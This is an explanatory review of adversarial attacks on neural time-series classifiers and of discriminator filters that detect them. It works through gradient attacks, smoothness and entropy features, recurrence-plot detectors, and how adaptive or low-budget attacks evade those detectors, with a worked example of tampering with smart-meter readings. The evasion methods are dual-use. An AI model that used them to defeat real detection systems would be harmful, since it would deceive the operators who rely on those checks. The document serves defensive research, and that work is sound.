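# Discriminator filters against adversarial perturbations in time series, and how adaptive attacks evade them

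## How time-series classifiers are attacked and where a filter sits

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat, a house's minute-by-minute power use, or the daily closing price of a share. A time-series classifier assigns such a list to one of a fixed set of classes. In *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz (2020) gives a medical example in which a model learns from labelled electrocardiograms of healthy people and heart patients to predict whether a new trace contains a pathology. Neural networks are good at this task, but, as with networks that classify images, an attacker can often make them return the wrong class by changing the input very slightly in a pattern designed for that purpose.

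Such a change is usually called an adversarial perturbation. One defence is a filter, in which a second network, the discriminator, scores each input before it reaches the classifier and rejects any that look perturbed.

A time series is a sequence $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ of $T$ measurements. The classifier $f$ assigns a probability to each class given $x$ and predicts the class with the highest probability. For example, $x$ might be a day of power readings from a kitchen appliance, taken every two minutes, so that $T = 720$, and the classes might be kettle, microwave and toaster. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) use a dataset of this kind from 251 households. They suggest that a resident might tamper with the readings to hide from the electricity supplier which appliances are in use.

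The resident adds a perturbation $\eta$ and sends $x' = x + \eta$ instead of $x$. A large enough perturbation would fool any classifier, so researchers cap its size. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the most that any single value may move, so $|\eta_i| \le \varepsilon$ at every time step $i$. Whether a given $\varepsilon$ is large depends on the scale of the data. Many of the series in these experiments are z-normalised, meaning shifted and rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. For these series, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lets the attacker move each reading by up to a tenth of a standard deviation.

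### Three attacks that follow the gradient

Training adjusts the parameters of a classifier $f$ to lower a loss $L(f(x), y)$, which is small when $f$ gives the true class $y$ a high probability. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input $x$ to raise the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per time step, giving the rate at which the loss changes as the input value at that step increases.

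Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest way to use it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Every value moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The attack costs one gradient computation.

Suppose a simple classifier, logistic regression, receives a series of five values. It computes a weighted sum $s = w \cdot x$ and gives class A the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The true class is A and the budget is 0.1.

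| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value $x_i$ | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight $w_i$ | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.40 | 0.80 | −0.40 | −0.80 | 0.40 |
| FGSM change | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Perturbed value $x'_i$ | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The original sum is 0.4, which gives class A a probability of 0.60. After the step, the sum is −0.3 and the probability is 0.43, so the prediction flips. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the step is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. For a neural network it is an approximation, because the gradient describes the slope only near $x$.

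The example also shows why small changes are enough. Each one pushes the sum in the same direction, so the total shift is $\varepsilon$ times the average size of a weight times the length of the series (here $0.1 \times 1.4 \times 5 = 0.7$). Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. This explanation implies that longer series should be easier to attack. However, *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) relays an objection from Tanay and Griffin that the original sum also grows with length, so length can't be the whole explanation.

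Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single leap with many small steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The clip moves any value outside the interval from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$ to the nearest endpoint. The attacker recomputes the gradient after each step, so the attack can adjust as the slope of the loss changes. Papers call this iterative gradient-sign attack BIM (basic iterative method) or iFGSM.

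The two names don't always mean the same thing. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, define iFGSM without the clip, and their $\varepsilon$ is the size of one step. Ten steps of 0.03 can move a value by 0.3, and forty can move it by 1.2, which is more than one standard deviation on normalised data. Their $\varepsilon = 0.03$ is therefore not a tighter constraint than the $\varepsilon = 0.1$ used by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues.

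Projected gradient descent (PGD) has almost the same formula as BIM:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is a projection, which replaces a series outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. When the budget is a cap on each time step, projecting is the same as clipping, so in practice PGD differs from clipped iFGSM in its starting point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), PGD starts from random points within the budget, 100,000 of them per example in one experiment, and runs from each until the loss stops rising. The paper argues that a model that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Sokerin and colleagues enforce a cap in their version of PGD but not in iFGSM, so only their PGD results hold under a true budget.

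These methods often work, though none is certain to work on a given input. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, who adapted FGSM and BIM from images to time series, trained a residual network (a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers) on each of 85 public datasets and attacked the test series with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. FGSM lowered accuracy by 43.2 percentage points on average and BIM by 56.89. On the kitchen appliances, they lowered it by 38.4 and 57 points. Short series held up better. In the dataset with the shortest series, records of Italian power demand with 24 values each, one example that the team examined closely changed class only at a budget of 0.3 or more. This fits the length argument, but datasets also differ in many other ways, and three simulated datasets were among the six hardest to attack.

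### The filtered pipeline

The defender now puts a discriminator $D$ in front of $f$. The discriminator gives each input $x$ a score between 0 (original) and 1 (perturbed). If the score is above a threshold $\tau$, the system rejects $x$. Otherwise, $x$ passes unchanged to $f$, which classifies it as before.

An attacker who stays within the budget used to have one thing to achieve. Now there are two, and the same perturbed series has to achieve both:

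$$f(x') \neq y \qquad \text{and} \qquad D(x') \le \tau$$

The joint success rate is the share of attacked inputs that both fool the classifier $f$ and pass the filter $D$. It can't be determined from the two separate rates alone. If 80% of attacked inputs fool the classifier and 70% pass the filter, the joint rate could be anything from 50% to 70%, depending on how many inputs do both. The filter helps most when the changes that mislead $f$ are the same ones that leave a regular trace $D$ can detect.

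Rejecting an input does not recover its correct class. Metzen and colleagues suggest falling back on a person, which for a heart trace would mean a cardiologist reading it. The cardiologist would also have to read the false alarms, so the defender can't simply set $\tau$ very low.

The idea comes from image classification. Metzen and colleagues trained a small detector network to tell original images from attacked copies, using one attacked copy per original. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that had pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, even though people could not see the changes. This detector branches off from the classifier's inner layers and takes the features computed there as input. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant closer to the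 $D$ above, a separate network that takes the raw input, and reports that a detector trained on attacks of one size failed on attacks of other sizes, especially smaller ones.

### What the attacker knows, and what the attack uses

An attacker with white-box access to a model has its parameters and can compute gradients through it. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, or craft perturbations on a substitute model and try them on the target. Perturbations often transfer between models in this way. When Ismail Fawaz and colleagues took series perturbed against the residual network and fed them to a network of a different design, the second network's accuracy fell by 38.2 points under FGSM and 42.8 under BIM. An attacker who queries the target directly doesn't need a substitute. In the version of the SimBA attack that Sokerin and colleagues use, the attacker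 picks a time step at random, raises or lowers its value slightly, and keeps the change if the probability of the true class falls.

An attacker may have different access to the classifier $f$ and the filter $D$. A company might build on a published classifier, whose parameters anyone can download, and keep its filter private. Metzen and colleagues regard access to the detector as the stronger assumption, because a system often has to show users the classifier's prediction but can keep the detector's output internal. This reasoning is weaker for a pipeline that refuses inputs, because users may see the refusal, and then anyone who can submit a series can learn something about $D$.

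An attack can be unadapted or adaptive, whatever access the attacker has to the filter. An unadapted attack is designed without regard to the filter. FGSM, BIM and PGD as written above are unadapted, since $D$ does not appear in their formulas. An adaptive attack is designed to fool $f$ and pass $D$ at the same time. (Metzen and colleagues call the two kinds of attacker static and dynamic.) Someone who knows every parameter of $D$ can still run plain BIM, and someone who knows only that a filter exists can adapt to it by choosing a perturbation that looks natural.

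How well a detector performs can depend on the attack used to test it. When Metzen and colleagues let the attacker use the detector's gradient as well as the classifier's, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's stayed below 30%. Retraining the detector during the attack brought its accuracy back above 70%. Later in 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* ran harder tests on a reimplementation of the same detector. It caught simple attacks with 99% probability, but a white-box attack designed against it defeated it completely. In 2019, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues warned in their work on time series that most detectors remain vulnerable to attacks built to fool them.

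In their time-series experiments, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues and Sokerin and colleagues also assume that the attacker can directly change the numbers the model receives, which favours the attacker. Someone who intercepts a meter's data can do that, but someone who can only switch appliances on and off would have to produce the perturbation physically. This may be possible, since Kurakin and colleagues showed that many adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, but their experiment was on images, not time series.

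### The UCR archive as a test bed

Most of the experiments on time series use the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled datasets that began at the University of California, Riverside, in 2002. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes its growth from 16 datasets to 128. It is still used, for example in *TSAQA* (2026), a question-answering benchmark that takes data from 37 of the datasets. The archive made results comparable in a field where researchers had often tested on data they had made themselves, but it has limits that matter for judging a filter.

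Many of the datasets are tiny. *TimePoint* (2025) lists 28 training and 28 test series for Coffee, which contains spectra of two kinds of coffee bean, and 23 training series for ECGFiveDays, which contains heart traces. A discriminator trained on Coffee with one attacked copy per original learns from 56 series. If its false alarm rate is measured on the 28 original test series, each false alarm adds 3.6 points, and even with no false alarms the true rate could be about 10% at 95% confidence. Attack results are just as coarse. On Beef, which has 30 test series, the accuracy losses of 56.7 and 66.7 points that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report for FGSM and BIM correspond to 17 and 20 more misclassified series.

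The archive's data are also tidier than a live feed. In most datasets, the series are aligned and equal in length, and each belongs to a known class. Dau and colleagues repeat a critic's point that the cricket data contain twelve umpire's signals, although the umpire is not signalling for perhaps 99% of a match. A deployed filter would receive a lot of harmless data that fits no known class, and archive results can't show how much of it the filter would reject.

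The choice of datasets can also make a method look better than it is. To show this, Dau and colleagues invented a deliberately silly method that throws away the first quarter of every series, and reported results on 20 datasets where it beat the standard baseline each time. Across the 85 datasets then in the archive, it won by at least a point on 19 and drew or lost on 66. They did not accuse anyone of choosing favorable datasets on purpose, but a reader who sees results for only a subset cannot rule it out.

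Sokerin and colleagues, whose experiments are the most relevant to discriminator filters, use six datasets: Coffee, Strawberry, PowerCons, FreezerRegularTrain, GunPoint and GunPointMaleVersusFemale. The datasets are diverse in subject matter, as they say, but Coffee and GunPoint are on Dau and colleagues' list of twelve "solved" datasets, on which at least one algorithm makes no errors. GunPointMaleVersusFemale includes the original GunPoint recordings and new ones of the same two actors made fifteen years later, so the six datasets are closer to five independent tests.

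## What standard attacks leave behind in a time series

FGSM and BIM began as attacks on images, and their perturbations are easier to see in time series. A slight change to many pixels leaves a photograph looking the same, but a similar change to a time series can make a smooth line plot visibly jagged. *SWAP* (2023) applies FGSM to both kinds of data and finds that the perturbation is generally less noticeable in images, while in time series it appears as very sharp peaks. A filter can use this jaggedness to detect an attack, provided the original series are not just as jagged.

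The pattern comes largely from the sign function, which discards the size of the gradient. FGSM therefore changes each value by the same amount, regardless of how sensitive the classifier is to it or how steep the series is at that point. Wherever the gradient changes sign between neighbouring time steps, one value goes up and the next goes down. BIM takes smaller steps, but if the gradient for a value keeps the same sign, the total change soon reaches the limit $\varepsilon$ and is clipped there. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, observe that this clipping often produces a sawtooth between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, which is easy to spot on a smooth series.

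### Measuring the sawtooth

To compare attacks, Pialla and colleagues adapted a penalty that drawing software uses to keep curves smooth. It is the average squared second difference:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\big(x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1}\big)^2$$

They divide by $T-1$, which makes no practical difference. The term in brackets is the change from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ minus the change from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$. If the two changes are equal, the three points lie on a straight line and the term is zero, however steep the line. A lower $s$ means a smoother series.

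A flat series with independent measurement noise of standard deviation 0.02 has an expected squared second difference of $(1 + 4 + 1) \times 0.02^2 = 0.0024$. A perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 has a second difference of $0.1 - 2(-0.1) + 0.1 = 0.4$ at each low point and −0.4 at each high point, so it adds 0.16 to the average squared second difference. The table compares this sawtooth with other perturbations that fit the same budget.

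| Perturbation, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Expected $s$ | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0024 | 1 |
| Alternating +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.1624 | 68 |
| +0.1 or −0.1 at random | 0.0624 | 26 |
| +0.1 at every step | 0.0024 | 1 |
| Sine wave of amplitude 0.1 and period 50 | 0.002401 | 1.0005 |

The sine wave adds only about 0.000001 to $s$, although its peaks are as high as the sawtooth's. A perturbation raises $s$ by changing direction often. Real gradient signs don't alternate perfectly (in the five-value example of FGSM above, they ran −, +, −, −, +), so an attack on a series like this one would usually raise $s$ less than 68-fold.

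Pialla and colleagues used $s$ to rank five versions of their attacks across the UCR archive, and BIM produced the roughest series. The sawtooth pattern remained even without the sign function. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small total change that alters the predicted class, made the smallest perturbation of all on a series from the Beef dataset, but it still left a fainter sawtooth. An attack that explicitly penalises differences between neighbouring changes produced the smoothest results.

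### Why flat stretches give an attack away

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, examined where in a series a perturbation is noticeable. They slid a five-point window along a series that BIM had perturbed with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and divided the spread of the perturbed values in each window by the spread of the original ones. The ratio was above 5 almost everywhere along a flat stretch, but stayed below 5 where the original ranged between 0 and 1. They describe this as a ratio of standard deviations, but their formula compares squared deviations, so a ratio of 5 means that the standard deviation has a little more than doubled.

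A simple calculation leads to the same conclusion. An alternating perturbation multiplies the expected squared spread within a five-point window by about 31 on the flat series from the table. It multiplies the same quantity by only about 1.5 on a ramp that climbs by 0.1 at each step, because the climb already spreads the values out. The second difference cancels a straight slope, so it would expose the perturbation equally well on both series. An attack's visibility therefore depends on both the statistic and the series, which is one reason detectors combine several features.

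### Two measures of disorder

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first detector built for attacked time series. The detector computed information-theoretic and chaos-theoretic measures of each series and looked for outliers. According to Kim and colleagues, the two measures were sample entropy and detrended fluctuation analysis. Researchers had developed both to study irregular signals such as heart rhythms.

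Sample entropy measures how well one part of a series predicts another:

1. Choose a window length $w$ and a tolerance $r$, usually 0.2 times the standard deviation of the series.
2. Take every run of $w$ consecutive values, and call two runs a match if no pair of corresponding values differs by $r$ or more. Let $B$ be the number of matching pairs.
3. Extend each run by one value and count the matches again. Let $A$ be this number.
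4. The sample entropy is $-\log(A/B)$.

The ratio $A/B$ is roughly the chance that two stretches that match for $w$ steps also match at the next one. A regular series has a ratio near 1 and an entropy near 0. In the series that Kim and colleagues examined, BIM raised the entropy from 0.08 to 0.30. With natural logarithms, that means the share of matches that survived the extra step fell from about 92% to 74%. The usual tolerance, which is $r = 0.2$ on z-normalised data, happens to suit an attack of this size, because two equal values end up 0.2 apart when the attack moves one up and the other down by 0.1.

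Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) measures how far the running total of a series strays from straight lines:

1. Subtract the mean of the series from every value, and form the running total $\tilde{x}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(x_i - \bar{x})$.
2. Cut the running total into segments of length $w$.
3. Fit a straight line to each segment by least squares. Write $\hat{x}_{w,t}$ for the value of the fitted line at time $t$.
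4. Compute the typical distance from the lines:

$$F(w) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\tilde{x}_t - \hat{x}_{w,t}\big)^2}$$

DFA and sample entropy respond to different changes. An alternating perturbation mostly cancels out in the running total, shifting it by no more than 0.1, so $F(w)$ rises only modestly. In Kim and colleagues' example, BIM raised $F(w)$ from 0.08 to 0.11. A single large spike hardly affects sample entropy, because most windows don't contain it, but it puts a step in the running total that no straight line fits.

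Abdu-Aguye and colleagues used these features to model normal series. According to Kim and colleagues, the model was a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the features of original series and classifies anything outside it as perturbed. The highest detection accuracy on any dataset was 97%, against FGSM and BIM.

*Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* (Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, 2023) describes the test conditions used to compare a new detector with one from 2020. The attacked series were those Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had published for 85 UCR datasets. The BIM attacks used ten steps of 0.05 with a cap of 0.1, so every perturbed value lies 0, 0.05 or 0.1 above or below the original. The 2020 detector was tested on three mixtures: half original and half FGSM, half original and half BIM, and one-third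 each of original, FGSM and BIM.

Accuracy on the third mixture is not directly comparable with accuracy on the first two, because a detector that rejected everything in the third would be 67% accurate. The SVM was set to treat about a tenth of its training series as outliers. If it also rejected a tenth of new originals, a false alarm rate of 10%, and caught every attack, it would still be 95% accurate on the first two mixtures and about 97% on the third.

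The detector also failed on 13 of the 85 datasets, where its features took degenerate values. Sample entropy can cause this because its formula gives no finite value when no runs match.

Kim and colleagues tested the same two measures more widely. They attacked three types of network (fully connected, convolutional and recurrent), computed the measures with windows of 3, 5, 7 and 9 points, and trained an SVM to separate originals from attacked copies. Average detection accuracy was between 85% and 88% for FGSM and between 78% and 87% for BIM, depending on the network. These averages cover 55 datasets on which detection was better than chance, out of 128 in the 2018 archive, so they may overstate the method's accuracy. On some datasets, accuracy depended heavily on which network was attacked. On LargeKitchenAppliances, the SVM detected BIM with 97% accuracy when the attack targeted the fully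 connected network, but 54% when it targeted the recurrent one. A filter tuned on attacks against one classifier may need retuning if the defender replaces that classifier.

### The recurrence-plot detector

The 2023 detector converts each series into an image called a recurrence plot, a square grid whose entry in row $t$ and column $u$ is the distance between the values at those two times, $R(t,u) = |x_t - x_u|$. For a flat series, every entry is zero. Adding an alternating perturbation of ±0.1 turns the plot into a checkerboard of 0 and 0.2. On real data, the perturbation appears as small local blemishes on a larger pattern, which image processing has standard tools for.

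Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar use two of these tools, morphological opening and closing. Opening removes bright specks smaller than a chosen neighbourhood, and closing fills in small dark ones. Both operations should change the plot of an original series very little and the plot of an attacked series more. For each of the three plots (plain, opened and closed), the detector subtracts a local average from every entry and divides the result by the local contrast plus one, using a 7 × 7 window. It then fits a two-parameter bell-shaped curve to the resulting values. This gives six features per series, which go to a one-class SVM with the same settings as in 2020.

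The new detector ranked significantly above both the old one and random guessing on all three mixtures, and it produced usable features on all 85 datasets. It also ranked first against PGD and a version of BIM with momentum, both run with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten steps of 0.01. However, these results are average ranks across datasets. They show how often one detector beat another, but not how many attacks either caught, so a detector could rank first on every dataset and still miss a third of the attacks.

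The new method computed the features 3.65 times as fast as the old one on average, and up to seven times as fast. The advantage shrinks as the series length $T$ grows, because the plot has $T^2$ entries. For the longest series, with 2,709 values, the new method ran at 0.62 times the speed of the old one.

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar also checked whether the detector is merely sensitive to noise. They added random noise to original series at about the strength of the attacks and plotted the features for two datasets, BeetleFly and 50words. The noisy series formed a group separate from both the originals and the attacked copies, which they take as evidence that the method can distinguish noise from an attack. The features may separate the two, but a one-class SVM has only one boundary, with the originals inside. Noisy series that lie well away from the originals could fall outside it and trigger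 an alarm, as an attack would.

Researchers disagree about how much of this analysis is necessary. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar argue that ordinary statistics and Fourier analysis fail because the perturbations are small. Yet *ReLATE+* (2025) screens series with Fourier and wavelet features. A perturbation that alternates at every step is also at the highest frequency a sampled series can contain. If the original series has little energy at that frequency, a simple statistic should be enough to detect it, as the 68-fold rise in $s$ suggests.

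The 2020 and 2023 detector results are best read as early findings on attacks that were not adapted to evade detection. The 2023 tests followed the earlier protocol, in which the attacker did not know that a detector existed. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar left for future work both attackers who know about the detector and the subtler Carlini and Wagner attack. In a later thesis, *On Defensive Mechanisms against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Timeseries Classification* (2025), Abdu-Aguye still presents the recurrence method as an advance on earlier detectors, but gives the limitations of detection as the reason for moving to a method that repairs attacked inputs.

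### When the trace is hard to see

A sawtooth is harder to detect in a naturally noisy series. If the measurement noise in the worked example had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.02, the original $s$ would be 1.5, and the alternating perturbation would raise it by only 11%. Kim and colleagues find something similar for DFA, which differs less between original and attacked series when the originals are already chaotic. On several datasets, their SVM did little better than chance even with both measures. Across all three networks and both attacks, its accuracy was between 51% and 53% for PigArtPressure and between 50% and 57% for Rock.

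A smaller budget also makes the perturbation harder to detect. An alternating perturbation adds $16\varepsilon^2$ to $s$, so cutting $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the addition a hundredfold. In the original example, $s$ would then rise by two-thirds instead of 68-fold, and ordinary variation between series could easily hide that rise. But the attack would succeed less often, a trade-off that Pialla and colleagues regard as a basic weakness of BIM. The 2023 tests kept $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 for all four attacks, so they don't show how quickly detection gets worse as the budget shrinks.

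Perturbing fewer points hides an attack less reliably. Kim and colleagues tried two ways to do this on the series described above. A search procedure removed about half of BIM's changes while keeping the wrong prediction, but the entropy barely fell, from 0.30 to 0.29. SparseFool, an image attack that limits the number of changes but not their size, needed to change only four of the 128 points. It left the entropy at its original 0.08, but the changes were so large that DFA rose to 0.12, and the SVM detected the attack. Across five datasets, detection accuracy averaged 92% for plain BIM, 84% for BIM with fewer changes and 89% for SparseFool.

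Attacking only a few time steps may work better in a live feed. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attack forecasts of household power use at fewer than 10% of time steps and claim this is harder to detect than a baseline that attacks every step. The model they attack predicts the next value in a stream instead of classifying a whole series, so the result does not directly apply to a filter that checks one complete series at a time.

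### Learning from normal data alone

The one-class detectors of 2020 and 2023 train without attacked series, so a defender who has never recorded an attack can use them, and their decision boundaries are not tied to a particular attack. Attacks still influence the design because the designer has to choose features that attacks are likely to disturb. Sample entropy works against BIM because BIM makes a series less regular. An attack that preserved regularity would evade detection no matter how well the SVM had learned what normal series look like.

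The boundary also depends on what the training data happened to contain. A loose electrode, a new model of sensor or a rare heart rhythm can put a harmless series outside it, and the SVM cannot distinguish such a series from an attacked one. A discriminator trained on labelled examples of harmless and attacked series can learn which differences indicate an attack. Kim and colleagues used the same two measures as Abdu-Aguye and colleagues but report higher detection rates, which they credit to the extra window sizes. But their SVM was also trained on attacked series, which may account for part of the improvement.

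## Training the discriminator, setting its threshold and measuring what it stops

A defender who needs labelled examples of attacks can make them, because the defender owns the classifier and can attack it freely. The usual recipe is:

1. Train the classifier $f$ and freeze its parameters.
2. Run an attack such as BIM against $f$ on each of the $n$ training series $x_i$, and keep the perturbed copy $x'_i$.
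3. Label every original 0 and every perturbed copy 1.
4. Train the discriminator $D$ to predict these labels by minimising the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log\big(1-D(x_i)\big) + \log D(x'_i)\Big]$$

An original that scores 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one that scores 0.9 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most.

The label depends only on whether the attacker changed the series. A perturbed copy gets the label 1 even if the attack failed and $f$ still predicts the right class. $D$ therefore learns to detect the traces of an attack whether or not it succeeded, and its accuracy includes rejections of attacks that had already failed.

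To measure that accuracy, the defender needs series that $D$ has never seen, and should set them aside before running the attack. Otherwise, an original can end up in the training set and its near-identical perturbed copy in the test set. Pialla and colleagues split the series of each dataset 80/20 into training and test sets before perturbing the series in each set.

The score has a precise meaning in the ideal case. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability density of $x$ among original series and $p_1(x)$ its density among attacked ones. With unlimited data, the discriminator that minimises the cross-entropy is

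$$D(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x) + p_1(x)}$$

A score of 0.5 then means that the series is as typical of attacked data as of original data. This corresponds to a 50% chance of an attack only if half of all incoming series are attacked.

The attack used in training also limits what $D$ can detect. Sokerin and colleagues trained a separate discriminator for each attack they studied, but the operator of a real filter would not know which attack to expect. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) tests detectors on attacks they were not trained on, using recordings of brain activity. Detectors trained on FGSM still worked well against PGD, which also follows the sign of the gradient, but many did much worse against the Carlini and Wagner attack. Many also failed on FGSM perturbations crafted without access to the classifier. Their AUC, the probability that a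 random attacked recording scores higher than a random original, fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

### A curriculum of weaker and weaker attacks

A detector can also fail on an attack it knows if the attacker turns the strength down, as the image detectors described earlier did. Sokerin and colleagues try to prevent this with a curriculum, a training schedule that moves from easy examples to hard ones:

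1. Attack every series with a large step size $\varepsilon$.
2. Train $D$ on the originals and the attacked copies. Its accuracy at this stage is usually close to 100%.
3. If the accuracy is above 90%, multiply $\varepsilon$ by 0.8, generate new attacked copies, and continue training $D$ on the originals and the new copies.
4. Repeat step 3 until the accuracy is no longer above 90%, then keep the current $D$.

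For iFGSM, training starts with attacks of ten steps of 0.03, which can move a value by up to 0.3. After $k$ cuts, the limit is $0.3 \times 0.8^k$. The reported number of cuts ranges from three or four to eight, depending on the model and dataset, so the weakest attacks in training could move a value by at most about 0.05 to 0.15. After eight cuts, a perfect sawtooth adds only about a thirty-sixth as much to the smoothness measure $s$ as at the start.

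Training stops only when $D$ fails to exceed 90% accuracy on the latest attack, so the 90% threshold doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the finished discriminator. Sokerin and colleagues also say that every discriminator was more than 85% accurate on small perturbations, which is consistent with this rule if accuracy in the last round was just below 90%. They don't say whether they measured these accuracies on series held back from training. If they used the training series, the figures are probably too high, especially for datasets as small as Coffee.

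It is also unclear how much the curriculum helps. Sokerin and colleagues say that ordinary training typically produces a weak discriminator, which is plausible, but they do not compare their discriminators with ones trained at a single strength.

For some combinations of dataset, model and attack, the team could not train a discriminator to the required accuracy. Their results cover 24 discriminators for each attack, one for each pairing of six datasets with four types of network. Nine discriminators, marked with asterisks in the results, fell short of the required accuracy, and the team relaxed the training rules for these. Four were for PGD, five were for the smoothed attack of Pialla and colleagues, and none were for iFGSM. Seven of the nine were on the two GunPoint datasets.

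The team found PGD hard to detect in general and used smaller networks for it. The difficulty is a little surprising, since PGD at its initial strength also moved each value by at most 0.3, and they do not explain it. Any attack looks well hidden against a weak discriminator, so we can learn less about the attacks from these nine cases than from the others.

### A small filter tested across the archive

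Pialla and colleagues ran a simpler test on far more varied data. Their target was InceptionTime, a deep convolutional classifier, and their filter was a small fully convolutional network. For each dataset in the UCR archive, they trained the filter on equal numbers of original and perturbed series and tested it on the held-out 20% and their perturbed copies. They always tested it on the kind of attack it was trained on.

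| Attack | Detection accuracy | Detection rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 61.99% | 24.0 points |
| Gradient attack with clipping | 56.97% | 13.9 points |
| Gradient attack without clipping | 56.50% | 13.0 points |
| Carlini and Wagner | 55.70% | 11.4 points |
| Smoothed gradient attack | 54.53% | 9.1 points |

The two gradient attacks in the middle of the table push the classifier's output probabilities away from their original values while penalising the total size of the perturbation. The smoothed attack also penalises jaggedness.

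The last column follows from the accuracy. On a test set that is half original and half perturbed,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}\big)$$

so the difference between the two rates is twice the accuracy minus one. Against BIM, the filter rejected perturbed series 24 points more often than original ones. It could have caught 24% of the attacks with no false alarms, or 62% with a false alarm rate of 38%, or all of them while rejecting 76% of the originals. Pialla and colleagues report only the accuracy, so there is no way to tell which of these is closest.

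They take the results as confirmation that patterns visible to the eye are also easier for a network to find. BIM, the easiest attack to detect, did produce the roughest series, and the smoothed attack, the hardest to detect, produced the smoothest. But the clipped gradient attack was the second easiest to detect even though it ranked second for smoothness. Detection accuracy for the three middle attacks differs by only about a point, though, and the paper doesn't report how much the accuracies would vary if the team retrained the filter.

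These results are poor for attacks that leave known traces. BIM ran for 1,000 iterations with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and a perturbation of that size should be obvious on a smooth series. Pialla and colleagues suggest that a deeper network would have done better.

### Why other studies report much higher accuracy

The SVM that Kim and colleagues trained on sample entropy and detrended fluctuation analysis averaged 78% to 87% against BIM, also with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Abdu-Aguye and colleagues reached 97% on their best dataset, and the discriminators of Sokerin and colleagues supposedly all scored above 85%. These results don't necessarily mean that the small convolutional network was a bad filter.

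The choice of datasets may explain much of the gap. Kim and colleagues' averages cover only the 55 datasets on which their SVM beat chance. If it were 50% accurate on each of the other 73 in the archive, its average against BIM over all 128 would be between 62% and 66%, hardly better than Pialla and colleagues' 62%. Sokerin and colleagues used six datasets, so their results cannot show how a filter would do on the other 122.

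The discriminator's architecture probably matters too, but a bigger network is not always better. Sokerin and colleagues usually gave the discriminator the same architecture as the classifier under attack, but they had to tune it for each case to avoid overfitting, and for PGD they chose networks smaller than the classifier. Pialla and colleagues used one small network throughout. With a few dozen training series, a large network can memorise the examples instead of learning what an attack looks like. An SVM given sample entropy as an input has an advantage when data is this scarce, because its designer has already chosen a feature that BIM disturbs.

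Attack strength can make a large difference, but it doesn't explain this gap, because the weakest attacks in Sokerin and colleagues' curriculum were in about the same range as Pialla and colleagues' BIM, or smaller. The effect of attack strength is clearer in *ReLATE+*, where the defender fits Fourier and wavelet detectors to clean data. On six datasets with several measurements at each time step, the better of the two detectors flagged at least 90% of attacked series for every attack except DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Against DeepFool, the rate was 54% on Cricket and 16% on NATOPS, a set of recorded aircraft-handling signals.

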